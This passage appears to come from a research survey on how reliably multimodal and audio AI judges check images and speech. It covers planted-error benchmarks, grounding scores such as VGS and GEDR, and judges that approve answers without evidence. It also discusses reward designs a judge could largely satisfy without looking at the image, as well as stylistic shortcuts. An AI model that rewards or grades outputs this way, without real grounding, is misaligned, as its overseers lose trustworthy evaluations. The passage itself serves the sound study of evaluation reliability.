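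With a black image, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 0.68 and GPT-5.1 0.19. With an unrelated image, the averages were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.30. In one case, a judge received a photograph of elephants instead of the financial report in question. It wrote that the image was unrelated, then approved the answer because its arithmetic was consistent.

High scores for unverifiable answers show that some recent judges approve answers without evidence, but do not prove that those judges ignore images when they have the right ones. Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by telling judges to inspect the question, image and answer separately before scoring. For GPT-5 mini, the figure with a black image rose from 0.11 to 0.37. Allowing the judge to decline helped less, because GPT-5 mini declined in only 9% of black-image cases.

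*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) found that four proprietary judges changed their verdicts 77% of the time when the image was blank, but only 57% of the time when it was the wrong image. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90% and 33%. A judge can therefore react to a missing image without checking what a real one contains. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, the same model reacted more strongly to an unrelated image than to a black one. The two studies used different questions and scoring, and a wrong chart may be harder to notice than a picture of elephants in place of a financial report.

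## Experiments that plant a single visual error

To test whether a judge checks an image, researchers can change one visual fact in a good output and see whether the verdict changes. The altered text is about as fluent, long and detailed as the original, which removes most of the clues a judge could use instead of the image, including the difference in detail behind informativeness bias. The researchers also know which version is worse without asking for anyone's preference. When the output is a generated image, they edit the image. Similar tests exist for speech.

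Khan and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, FOCUS, from 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for generating images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro Image generated the pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro then planted errors in the answers by rewriting them, and in the pictures by writing editing instructions for the image model. People reviewed every case and rejected edits that were too obvious or had not worked.

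FOCUS contains 3,097 errors of 39 kinds, plus 992 edits that the reviewers considered harmless, such as paraphrases. One error changes strawberries to raspberries in an answer about a fruit display, and another changes the rainbow sprinkles on some cupcakes to chocolate sprinkles. Some cases don't depend on a false visual fact. One edit changes "orange tabby cat" to "feline", which is vaguer but true. Another kind of edit makes an answer contradict itself, which a judge could notice without the picture.

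### How often the judges missed the error

Khan and colleagues tested four judges in three formats, and a miss means something different in each:

- When the judge scores one output alone, it misses the error if the original and altered versions get the same score.
- When it compares the two versions, it misses the error if it fails to choose the original.
- When it scores the altered version with the original as a reference, it misses the error if it gives a perfect score.

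The table shows the percentage of errors missed. "Criteria" means that the judge rated qualities such as completeness and visual grounding separately.

| Output | Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Alone, plain prompt | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Text | Alone, criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Text | With reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
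| Text | Pair, plain prompt | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Text | Pair, criteria | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Image | Alone, plain prompt | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Image | Alone, criteria | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| Image | With reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| Image | Pair, plain prompt | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Image | Pair, criteria | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |

In every format, the judges missed more errors in generated images than in text. Comparing pairs worked better than scoring outputs one at a time, and separate criteria usually helped. A general scoring rubric without separate criteria did not help, and Claude's miss rate for single answers rose from 41.6% to 47.6% when it used one.

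When judges scored one answer at a time, they had the most trouble with errors about directly visible facts and errors of interpretation, such as calling a kimono a sari. Comparing two answers reduced both problems considerably. In generated images, the hardest errors to catch were violations of physics or common sense, such as ice that should have melted. The easiest were clashes within a scene, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon. With a reference image, corrupted lettering was unexpectedly hard to catch.

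These results come from the highest reasoning setting that each judge offered. Khan and colleagues also tried lower settings, using separate criteria with detailed instructions. More reasoning helped judges score text alone, but for single images the medium setting was best. In paired comparisons, more reasoning generally made the results worse. The researchers could not see the models' reasoning, so they could only speculate about why.

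### Reactions to harmless edits

A judge that changes its score after an error is planted may be reacting to the edit rather than the error. The harmless edits roughly indicate how often this happens. The next table shows how often the score of a single text answer changed.

| Judge | Plain prompt, after an error | Plain prompt, after a harmless edit | Criteria, after an error | Criteria, after a harmless edit |
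|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7 | 56.6 | 72.2 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 57.5 |

When GPT-5.4 scored separate criteria, it missed far fewer errors, but its scores changed just as often after harmless edits. Part of the apparent improvement arises because Khan and colleagues count an error as missed only if every relevant score stays the same, so adding criteria gives more chances for one of them to change. The count also leaves out the size of each change, and errors may have lowered scores more than harmless edits did.

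Scores changed less often overall for generated images than for text, but with a plain prompt, the difference between errors and harmless edits was 8.5 to 13.5 points for images and 1.5 to 11.1 points for text. So the higher miss rates for images don't necessarily mean that the judges were worse at telling errors from harmless edits.

Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem. Harmless edits left the verdict unaffected in only 11% to 35% of comparisons. When the edit introduces an error, a verdict counts as affected if the judge chooses the original. If Khan and colleagues applied the same rule to harmless edits, Gemini chose the original in about 85% of harmless pairs with a plain prompt, compared with 87% of pairs containing an error. It may have chosen the original for reasons unrelated to the planted fact, such as slightly awkward wording in the edited version. Some edits may also have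 made an answer slightly worse in ways the reviewers thought too minor to penalise.

### Planted errors in answers for blind users

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *VIABLE*, using answers written for blind and low-vision people, who often cannot check what a system tells them. The answers described video clips of streets, rooms and hands at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted 12 kinds of failure in correct answers, including false visual details and unsafe advice.

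GPT-5.4, the best judge, chose the unaltered answer in 65.4% of pairs, whichever answer came first. It chose the altered answer in both orders in about 21% of pairs, and in the rest its choice depended on the order. Given two guesses at the kind of failure, it was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the best open model and about 17% for random guessing.

Two members of the research team audited 200 of the altered answers. They found the intended failure in 94.8% and an unintended one in 6.8%, so faulty test items can explain only a small part of these results.

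Internal contradictions, such as a drawer that a person closes and that then somehow "opens again", were among the hardest failures to name. They can be detected from the text alone, so better vision would not be enough to fix a judge that misses them.

### Asking the judge what it sees

A miss rate doesn't show whether a judge misread the image. To find out, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave the judge a correct answer and a version in which only the visual details were wrong, then also asked it directly about the disputed visual detail. When the judge failed to score the correct answer higher, they used its reply to the direct question to tell whether it had misread the image or could read it but had not applied what it read.

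| Judge | Misread the image (%) | Read it correctly but did not apply it (%) | All errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

Park and colleagues call both failures *perceptual judgment bias*. In one example, a table lists eight Nobel Prize winners for Canada in the 1990s and one for Italy. The answer being judged gave the numbers as seven and three, for a difference of four. Flex-Judge read the table correctly and worked out that the difference was seven, but it still called the answer accurate and scored it 5 out of 5, while people had scored it 1.

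The two failures are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. In another example, a judge counted nine and seven green particles in two flasks, the same numbers as in the incorrect answer it was judging. A judge might count correctly on its own but miscount after reading a wrong answer. Park and colleagues' method would record that miscount as a correct reading that the judge did not apply.

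A judge can also answer the direct question correctly by luck, which would also inflate the middle column. The split would be easier to interpret alongside the judge's accuracy on all the direct questions. If a judge answered 80% of them correctly but its verdicts were unrelated to what it could read, 80% of its wrong verdicts would fall in the middle column. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the actual share was 54%. If its accuracy on the direct questions was higher than that, it was less likely to give a wrong verdict when it could read the image.

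Park and colleagues also tested answers with both faulty reasoning and a visual error. The untrained judges preferred the correct answer over these more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell by over 10 points when the reasoning was plausible and only the visual details were wrong.

### Training a judge on planted errors

Perception-Judge, in the last row of the table, is Flex-Judge after further training on planted errors. Flex-Judge originally learned to judge from text alone. To make the training data, Park and colleagues took preferred answers from MMPR, a public collection of preferred and rejected answers, and kept those that matched the known solution. A strong model such as GPT-5 listed a few visual details that mattered to each question but did not appear in its wording. It then wrote two worse versions of each answer, one that changed visual details but kept the logic and one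 that also broke the logic. The final set has about 3,000 examples.

During training, the judge scores all three answers, and the scores put them in order. The right order is the correct answer, then the one with only visual errors, then the one with both kinds. The reward is

1 − (number of swaps between neighbours needed to restore the right order) / 3.

The judge receives 1 for the right order, 2/3 for an order with a single swap, and 0 for a complete reversal or output in the wrong format.

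A judge could earn most of this reward without looking at the image. If it recognised the broken logic from the text and guessed the order of the other two answers, it would average (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. The remaining sixth depends on telling the correct answer from the one with visual errors. This difference in reward can be enough for the judge to learn from, because the training algorithm compares several verdicts on the same three answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

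Training reduced the total error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors in which the judge did not apply a correct reading fell by almost half, while misreadings fell by less than a third. This is consistent with the training mainly teaching the judge to use what it could already read.

Another possible explanation is that Perception-Judge learned to recognise stylistic traces that the rewriting model may have left in the answers it altered. Li, Wen and colleagues' text-only reward model similarly picked out the hallucinated answers in POVID without any images. Testing Perception-Judge with the images removed would help rule out this explanation.

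The improvement was also smaller on ordinary answers. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the judge's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. Park and colleagues separately trained three versions of the judge on 10,000 examples each. The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was 0.404 before training. It rose to 0.454 with ordinary preference pairs, 0.458 with pairs containing planted errors, and 0.476 with planted errors and the ranking reward. Most of the gain therefore did not require planted errors or the ranking reward.

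Perception-Judge still fails on some spatial questions. It called one answer "quite accurate" for claiming that a man was holding a plate at a 90-degree angle, though people had given that answer 1 out of 5.

### Describing the images first

*MJ1* presents a judge that describes the images before it evaluates the answers. Models tend to pay less attention to an image as they write more text, so a score at the end of a long analysis may depend on it very little. The judge therefore works in five steps:

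1. It describes what each image shows.
2. It lists the claims in each answer.
3. It checks the claims against its descriptions.
4. It compares the answers on criteria such as accuracy.
5. It scores each answer from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The judge already has both answers in its input when it writes the descriptions, so a false claim in either one could still influence what it reports, as may have happened with the green particles.

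The MJ1 paper first tested these instructions on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B without further training, using 500 pairs from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain on reasoning could easily be chance.

In another test, the team replaced the images with a grey square or with images from other items. Accuracy fell close to chance in both cases. The judges in Zou and colleagues' experiments depended much less on the image, but they were comparing written answers, which offer more clues in the text than image editing pairs do.

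The team then trained the model on about 70,000 examples. The model received one reward for choosing the right answer and another if it still preferred the same answer after the two swapped places. Before the second reward was added, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it chose each nearly equally often. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would also pass the swap test, so this reward alone doesn't make a judge check the image. The team acknowledges that a model could in principle write consistent descriptions that are unrelated to the image.

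The trained judge averaged 77.0% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, up from the base model's 58.5%. It beat Gemini 3 Pro on image generation (80.2% to 74.4%) and image editing (78.1% to 74.9%), but trailed it by about three points on the other two tasks. The team did not train a version without the descriptions or without the swap reward, so it is unclear how much either contributed to the 18.5-point gain. The examples alone may account for much of it.

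### Why judges miss errors they could see

The judges in FOCUS probably didn't miss errors for lack of evidence, because they had the full image and human reviewers had confirmed the errors. Park and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread images about as often as it failed to apply a correct reading. But that model is small, and the balance may differ in the leading systems that Khan and colleagues tested.

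Khan and colleagues checked Gemini's written justifications and found that they usually didn't mention the errors its scores had missed. This would be true whether Gemini misread a detail or never checked it, so the justifications don't show which happened.

A failure to check would also help explain why judges do better when they compare pairs. When two answers differ only in whether they mention strawberries or raspberries, the difference shows the judge which fact to check. A judge that is given a single answer has to choose among dozens of claims, and if it checks only a few, it will miss many errors it could have confirmed.

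The remedies fit this explanation, although the researchers tested them on different judges and benchmarks. MJ1's instructions added 1.7 to 3.8 points without training. Zhao and colleagues gave judges tools for extracting visual evidence and a guided procedure for diagnosing failures, which improved their naming of failures by 4.6 points on average. A general description of a bakery shelf may leave out the colour of the sprinkles, which a judge would need to check a claim about them. Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, avoids this problem by starting from the claims in the answers, and some judges gained more from it.

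The balance of causes probably varies between judges. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) tests judges on events in simulated grid worlds, where the simulator records what happened. It tests separately for biased responses, sensitivity to how the material is presented, and failure to tell apart events with different causes. Irrelevant visual cues can also shift or inflate scores. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found that adding an image made judges' verdicts on text unstable, even though the judges had been told to disregard it.

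### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) compared deliberate errors with natural ones. People wrote false answers to questions about images, and five vision-language models produced ordinary answers to questions from the same sources. Three annotators marked the hallucinations in every answer. A Gemma 3 judge then classified the hallucination, if any, in each answer. It was right for 66.4% of the human-written answers, but only 45.9% to 57.4% of the models' answers, depending on the model.

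This suggests that deliberate errors are easier to identify, though the two sets also contained different proportions of each kind of error, and correct answers were much more common among the models' outputs. The ranking of judges was more consistent. Across ten judges and four languages, the correlation between results on human-written answers and results on each model's answers was between 0.71 and 0.92. A benchmark of deliberate errors may therefore be useful for choosing a judge even if it gives the wrong miss rate. In a related argument about text, Belikova and Rykov (2026) say in *Mycelium* that a hallucination detector's score describes the detector together with the benchmark used to test it.

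Gemini produced the errors in FOCUS, and it had to recognise strawberries before it could deliberately turn them into raspberries. Few of the planted errors are therefore likely to involve details that Gemini cannot read. Those details matter most when the policy perceives more than the judge, and also when both misread an image in the same way. Gemini was also one of the judges, so the test may have suited it better than the other judges.

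Park and colleagues discarded altered responses whose final answer was still correct. Their training data would therefore exclude a caption that correctly names a street but adds a parked car that isn't there, although such additions are common hallucinations.

Real outputs also differ in more than one fact. Khan and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the reference answers with newly generated ones worded differently. Gemini's miss rate for text rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen3.5's from 21.8% to 23.1%. For images, the new references lowered the miss rates, to 16.5% for Gemini and 17.3% for Qwen3.5. The advantage of comparing pairs may shrink more than this when two answers make entirely different claims, because the judge then has many differences to check.

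A judge's miss rate during training also depends on the mix of errors the policy makes. FOCUS has between 43 and 108 examples of each kind of error, so its average miss rate gives every kind a broadly similar weight. If training shifts the policy towards errors that its judge misses, as in the illustration with catch rates, that average will understate the miss rate. It could also overstate the miss rate on ordinary outputs, because the reviewers removed the most obvious errors. To measure the miss rate during training, a developer would need to collect the policy's outputs at several stages and have people mark the errors in them, which works only for errors that people can perceive.

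## What a low score for image use does and does not show

The experiments above mostly planted a false claim in a text and left the picture unchanged. An auditor can also keep the text and edit the picture so that the false claim becomes true. A judge that uses the picture should then change its verdict. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban show that a judge can fail this test and still use the picture.

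### The Verdict Grounding Score

Their procedure, GroundJudge, starts with a question about an image and a correct answer with its reasoning. It then makes a copy of the answer with one visual fact changed. Suppose a bar in a chart has the value 40 and the altered answer gives 60. The auditor measures three things:

- the *detection rate*, or GEDR (grounded-error detection rate): how often the judge scores the correct answer above the altered one, using the original chart
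- the *flip rate*: how often the verdict on the altered answer changes when the auditor redraws the bar at 60
- the *re-encoding response*: how often that verdict changes when the auditor re-encodes the image file without changing what it shows

The *Verdict Grounding Score* is then

VGS = flip rate − re-encoding response.

The subtraction keeps random verdict changes from raising a judge's score. Across the audit, verdicts changed after 41.0% of the edits that made the claim true, but after only 3.8% of the re-encodings. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which measures what vision-language models rely on when they answer questions, uses a similar control. On two models, its placebo edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the relevant object did.

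A judge that ignores the image has a VGS of 0. A judge that is always right has a VGS of 1, but so does a judge that is always wrong, because both judges' verdicts flip every time. VGS therefore measures whether the verdict depends on the image, not whether it is correct.

### Two judges with the same low score

A judge that never consults the chart gets a VGS of 0 if it rejects the value of 60 both before and after the edit. A judge that does use the chart can also get 0. If it reads 40 in the original chart and still reads 40 after the auditor redraws the bar, it rejects the claim both times, yet it would catch the same error in ordinary work.

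Models sometimes repeat their first answer in this way, especially when an edited picture contradicts a familiar fact. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed a familiar number, such as how many legs an animal has. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 normal images it counted correctly, it gave the same answer after the edit.

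Khanbayov and Kurban use the term *reading* for the value that a judge bases its verdict on. The reading stays the same if the judge doesn't perceive the edit, or if it perceives the edit but gives more weight to what it expects. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) argues that the second case is common, because models encode the visual facts correctly and then fail to act on them. VGS is low in both cases, so it can't show which one occurred.

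### Working out the effect of the edit

The detection rate helps because it uses only the original image. Let p₁ be the share of details the judge reads correctly in the original images, and p₂ the share it reads correctly after the edits.

1. With the original chart, the judge scores the correct answer higher if it reads the bar as 40. If it reads 50, neither answer matches and both get the same score. GEDR therefore equals p₁.
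2. The judge rejects the altered answer with the original chart, and accepts it with the edited chart only if it now reads 60. The flip rate therefore equals p₂, and VGS equals p₂ minus the re-encoding response.
3. Subtracting VGS from GEDR gives p₁ − p₂ plus the re-encoding response.

Rearranging gives the drop in read accuracy:

p₁ − p₂ = (GEDR − VGS) − re-encoding response.

Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge in the audit, had an average GEDR of 0.87 and an average VGS of 0.70. Khanbayov and Kurban report a drop of 0.14, which leaves about 0.03 of the 0.17 gap for the re-encoding response. If the assumptions hold, this judge read 87% of the details correctly in the original images and 73% after the edits. An auditor who saw only the VGS would underestimate how well it reads the images it will actually receive.

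The identity also implies that VGS can't be higher than GEDR unless an edit makes a detail easier to read. The auditor's typical mistake is therefore to discard a judge that does use the image.

If the correct and altered answers are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignores the image will prefer the correct one at most half the time. A GEDR clearly above 0.5 is therefore evidence that the judge uses the image, whatever its VGS.

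### Nine judges on four datasets

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on 100 chart questions from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista, with a VGS of 0.44 and a GEDR of 0.38, a difference of one question out of 16.

The researchers noticed this order before they derived the theory that explains it, so they wrote down a prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it. The order held on all four datasets, but one more judge is a small test.

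ChartQA is the best dataset for applying the identity because it is one of the two larger ones and a bar can have many values. The last column in the table follows from the other three.

| Judge on ChartQA | GEDR | VGS | Re-encoding response | Drop in read accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| InternVL3 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
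| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL detected errors in the original charts about equally often, but their VGS differed by 0.20. An auditor who saw only VGS would think Qwen2.5-VL was much better at using charts.

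Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low on both measures, so its GEDR score does not make up for the other. But it caught 82% of the logical errors that the researchers planted in the same answers, so its trouble was specifically with the visual facts.

Llama-3.2-Vision's result is ambiguous because a judge that ignored the charts and guessed would also get a GEDR of 0.51 and a VGS of about 0. Under the identity, these figures imply a large drop in read accuracy only if the judge's detections came from reading the charts.

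Khanbayov and Kurban count six false alarms, cases where an auditor who rejects any judge with a VGS below 0.20 would reject one with a GEDR above 0.5. But in four of the six, GEDR was between 0.51 and 0.58, too close to 0.5 to rule out guessing on samples of this size. The two convincing cases are Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, with a VGS of 0.19 and a GEDR of 0.71, and Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA.

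### A perfect detection rate and a score of zero

Llama-3.2-Vision had a GEDR of 1.00 and a VGS of 0.00 on ScienceQA. Each question asked for the capital of the state highlighted on a map of the United States. The judge preferred the correct answer to an altered one for all 22 maps. When the researchers highlighted a different state, making the altered answer correct, the judge still preferred the original answer every time.

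According to the identity, the judge's read accuracy fell from 100% to zero, but this result probably comes from the cut-off used to convert its numerical scores into verdicts. After the edit, the judge's average score dropped from 8.2 to 6.5, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off, so VGS recorded no change.

Khanbayov and Kurban also asked four of the judges directly what the images showed. For Llama-3.2-Vision on the original maps, the share of correct replies differed from GEDR by 0.86, so that share must have been about 0.14. The cut-off doesn't explain this gap, because GEDR compares two scores without using a cut-off. Perhaps the judge could recognise the right answer when shown it but could not name the detail unaided.

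The result is still good evidence that the judge used the maps, since the open-weight judges detected at most 64% of these errors without an image. But it only weakly supports the identity, because GEDR was supposed to equal the judge's read accuracy. On MathVista, the same judge gave every answer the same score under every condition, so GEDR and VGS were both exactly 0.

### Where the identity breaks down

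The derivation assumes that the verdict depends on a single visual detail and that the judge scores the correct and altered answers by the same rule. The second assumption failed on MathVista. The researchers questioned four judges directly, and three of them gave about 7 to 9 points out of 10 to correct answers ending in "yes" but only 3 to 5 to equally correct answers ending in "no". A judge with this bias can prefer one answer for reasons unrelated to the picture.

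Removing every clue from the text is also hard. In an early version of the map questions, the answer named the highlighted state, so a judge that knew the state capitals could spot the error without the map. Removing the name from the answer didn't help, because the question also named the state. Even after the researchers reworded the question, the false capital was usually missing from the four answer options, so a judge could still tell it was wrong without the map. Fixing this reduced the set from 48 questions to 22.

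Another assumption is that a judge that misreads the original image never happens to read the false value. This is reasonable for a bar in a chart, but it cannot hold when a detail has only two possible values, as in HallusionBench and MathVista, because every misreading then produces the false value.

A judge might always read "yes" on a set where half the original images call for "yes" and half for "no". It is right half the time both before and after the edits, so its read accuracy doesn't fall. Its verdicts never change, so its VGS is 0, and its GEDR is 0.5. The identity would give a drop of 0.5.

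Half of the 36 combinations involve details with only two possible values. The expected order held in 17 of those 18, but the theory does not guarantee it for two-valued details. Details in ScienceQA have more than two possible values, but the dataset has only 22 questions. The overall drop of 0.14 for Gemini-3.5-Flash averages all four datasets, so its drop of 0.11 on ChartQA is a better estimate.

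The edits seem sound. People checked 50 from ChartQA and 50 from HallusionBench and found them all valid. To see whether judges reacted to traces left by the editing tool, the researchers replaced the re-encoded control image with one in which the same tool had edited an irrelevant part. This changed VGS by only 0.025 on average for eight of the judges. After seven rounds of improvements, people still accepted only 70% of the edits to photographs from GQA, a collection of real-world scenes, and the researchers dropped that dataset. More than half of the failures were colour changes that people could not perceive.

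The reason judges miss valid edits is less clear. If the edits were too subtle, larger ones should produce more changed verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban varied how far they moved the bars in the charts and found no such increase for three of four judges, and a statistically significant but tiny one for the fourth. A large gap between GEDR and VGS therefore shows that something kept the verdict from changing with the edit, but not that the edit was hard to see.

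### Steady verdicts that are wrong

The re-encoding response measures whether a judge's judgment stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. *GridWM-Judge* tests this more broadly, using simulated agents that collect keys, open doors and look for a goal in a small grid world. Judges see a series of frames and decide whether the agent succeeded. The benchmark varies the order of the frames, their appearance and the wording of the prompt.

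Among 13 vision-language models, those better at predicting the next frame did not give steadier verdicts, and were sometimes less steady when the order or appearance of the frames changed. The paper attributes this to weaker models giving nearly the same verdict every time, while stronger models respond to the events shown and react to irrelevant changes as well as relevant ones.

This does not rule out that better perception would help. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, the expanded version of the study, ten models chose the next frame from four options with accuracies between 17.5% and 28.2%. Guessing gives 25%, and with 103 questions none of these results is clearly above that. The models hardly differed in this skill, and none had shown that it had it.

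The expanded study is more informative about constant verdicts. It pairs each successful run with a failed one in which the agent takes the same actions but the world differs, for example because the goal has moved. The judge also sees a successful example of the task. The table shows percentages for 432 pairs.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
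| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 93.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-32B accepted everything, so its verdicts were perfectly steady and 50% accurate but didn't separate success from failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly everything, so its high rejection rate for failures is weak evidence that it noticed them. Its behaviour also depended on the prompt. In a separate comparison on matched runs, asking for a structured verdict instead of a direct one raised the share of pairs it got entirely right from 22.4% to 54.1%.

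Another experiment replaced the frames with text that gave selected facts from the simulator, such as what the agent had done, but not whether it had succeeded. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right 76.5% of the time, up from 46.9% with frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 60.2% to 92.9%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in getting facts from the frames, including those needed to work out the task. The gain for GPT-5.4 is less certain, because it varied so much between environments that a stricter analysis could not rule out a gain of zero.

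### What to measure together

Khanbayov and Kurban recommend never reporting VGS without GEDR. Adding GEDR takes little extra work, because it needs only the original image and the two versions of the answer. The auditor should also measure detection with no image at all, since the limit of 0.5 for a judge that ignores the image holds only if the text contains no clues.

If VGS is low but GEDR is high, the judge could detect the error in the original, but its verdict did not follow the edit. Asking the judge directly about the edited detail and checking its scores before applying a cut-off can help explain why. If both measures are low, the judge may be ignoring the image, misreading it or giving everything the same score. Measuring acceptance rates separately for true and false claims will show whether it is giving everything the same score, which a single figure for accuracy or steadiness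 can hide.

An auditor who wants to use a judge to select outputs should also test how well it selects. When Khanbayov and Kurban had judges choose among several answers about each chart, VisualPRM-8B picked one with a visual error 42% of the time, despite having the second-highest average VGS in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest GEDR on those charts, did so 11% of the time. Across eight judges, neither VGS nor GEDR reliably predicted which would choose best.

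## Judges of speech that follow the words and miss the tone

A transcript leaves out *paralinguistic cues*, the features of speech other than its words, such as tone, pitch, rhythm and timing. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a voice assistant that the city plans to build a mall nearby. The assistant can share the excitement if the user sounds happy, but it should ask what worries them if they sound angry. The transcript is the same in both cases, so it can't show which reply fits.

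Developers increasingly use *audio-language models*, which take both sound and text as input, to judge such replies. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether these judges use the tone they receive. As in tests that edit a chart to see whether the verdict changes, they changed the voice while keeping the words the same.

### The same words in two emotions

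Miller and colleagues took 189 sentences whose words fit several emotions. A speech generator read each sentence with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a reply suited to each without naming the emotion. The study then used two tests. Its terms differ from those of the image studies, because the judge receives two replies in both tests:

- In the *pointwise* test, the judge hears one recording and picks the reply that suits it.
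- In the *pairwise* test, the judge hears both recordings and matches each to a reply.

The pointwise test is closer to a judge's ordinary work, because a real user says something only once. Guessing scores 50% on either test. A judge that ignores the recording and always prefers the same reply also scores 50% on the pointwise test.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the eleven judges. "Cued" means that the prompt told the judge to focus on tone of voice and not the words.

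| Judge | Pointwise | Pointwise, cued | Pairwise | Pairwise, cued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2 | 65.3 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 58.7 | 79.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.1 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 54.1 |

Without the cue, all eleven judges scored between 48% and 56% on the pointwise test. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but its score was barely distinguishable from guessing. On the pairwise test, the four Gemini models did far better, while the other seven stayed near chance.

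Gemini's gap may come from a preference for one of the replies. Suppose a judge scores the reply meant for an angry user 2 points higher because it is better written. The angry recording adds 1 point to that lead and the sad recording takes 1 away. In the pointwise test, the judge picks the same reply both times, by 3 points and by 1, and is right once. In the pairwise test, the 2 points count equally towards both possible matchings and cancel out, so even a slight sensitivity to tone gives the right answer.

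To check for differences between paired replies, Miller and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each reply's relevance and naturalness on a five-point scale. The two replies in a pair differed by an average of 0.74 points in relevance and 0.69 in naturalness. The researchers considered this balanced, but gaps of that size could still give one reply an advantage.

Five people also took the pointwise test with the cue. They judged 50 recordings each and scored between 62% and 100%, with the lowest scores coming from non-native speakers of English. Gemini 3 Pro's cued score of 65.3% is near the bottom of that range. Five listeners are too few to estimate how well people do in general, but the best scores show that the recordings contained enough information to choose correctly.

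### Perceiving the emotion and using it

To find out where a judgment goes wrong, Miller and colleagues asked each judge three questions about every recording:

1. Which of two emotions does the speaker express?
2. Which reply fits, given a transcript and the correct emotion in writing?
3. Which reply fits, given only the recording? This is the pointwise test.

The answers define eight outcomes.

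| Names the emotion | Picks the reply when told the emotion | Picks the reply from audio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Failure at every stage |
| No | Yes | No | Failure to perceive the emotion |
| Yes | No | No | Failure to connect the emotion to a reply |
| Yes | Yes | No | "Potemkin" failure: has both skills but doesn't combine them |
| No | No | Yes | Accidental success |
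| No | Yes | Yes | Success without perceiving the emotion |
| Yes | No | Yes | Success without connecting the emotion to a reply |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reliable judgment |

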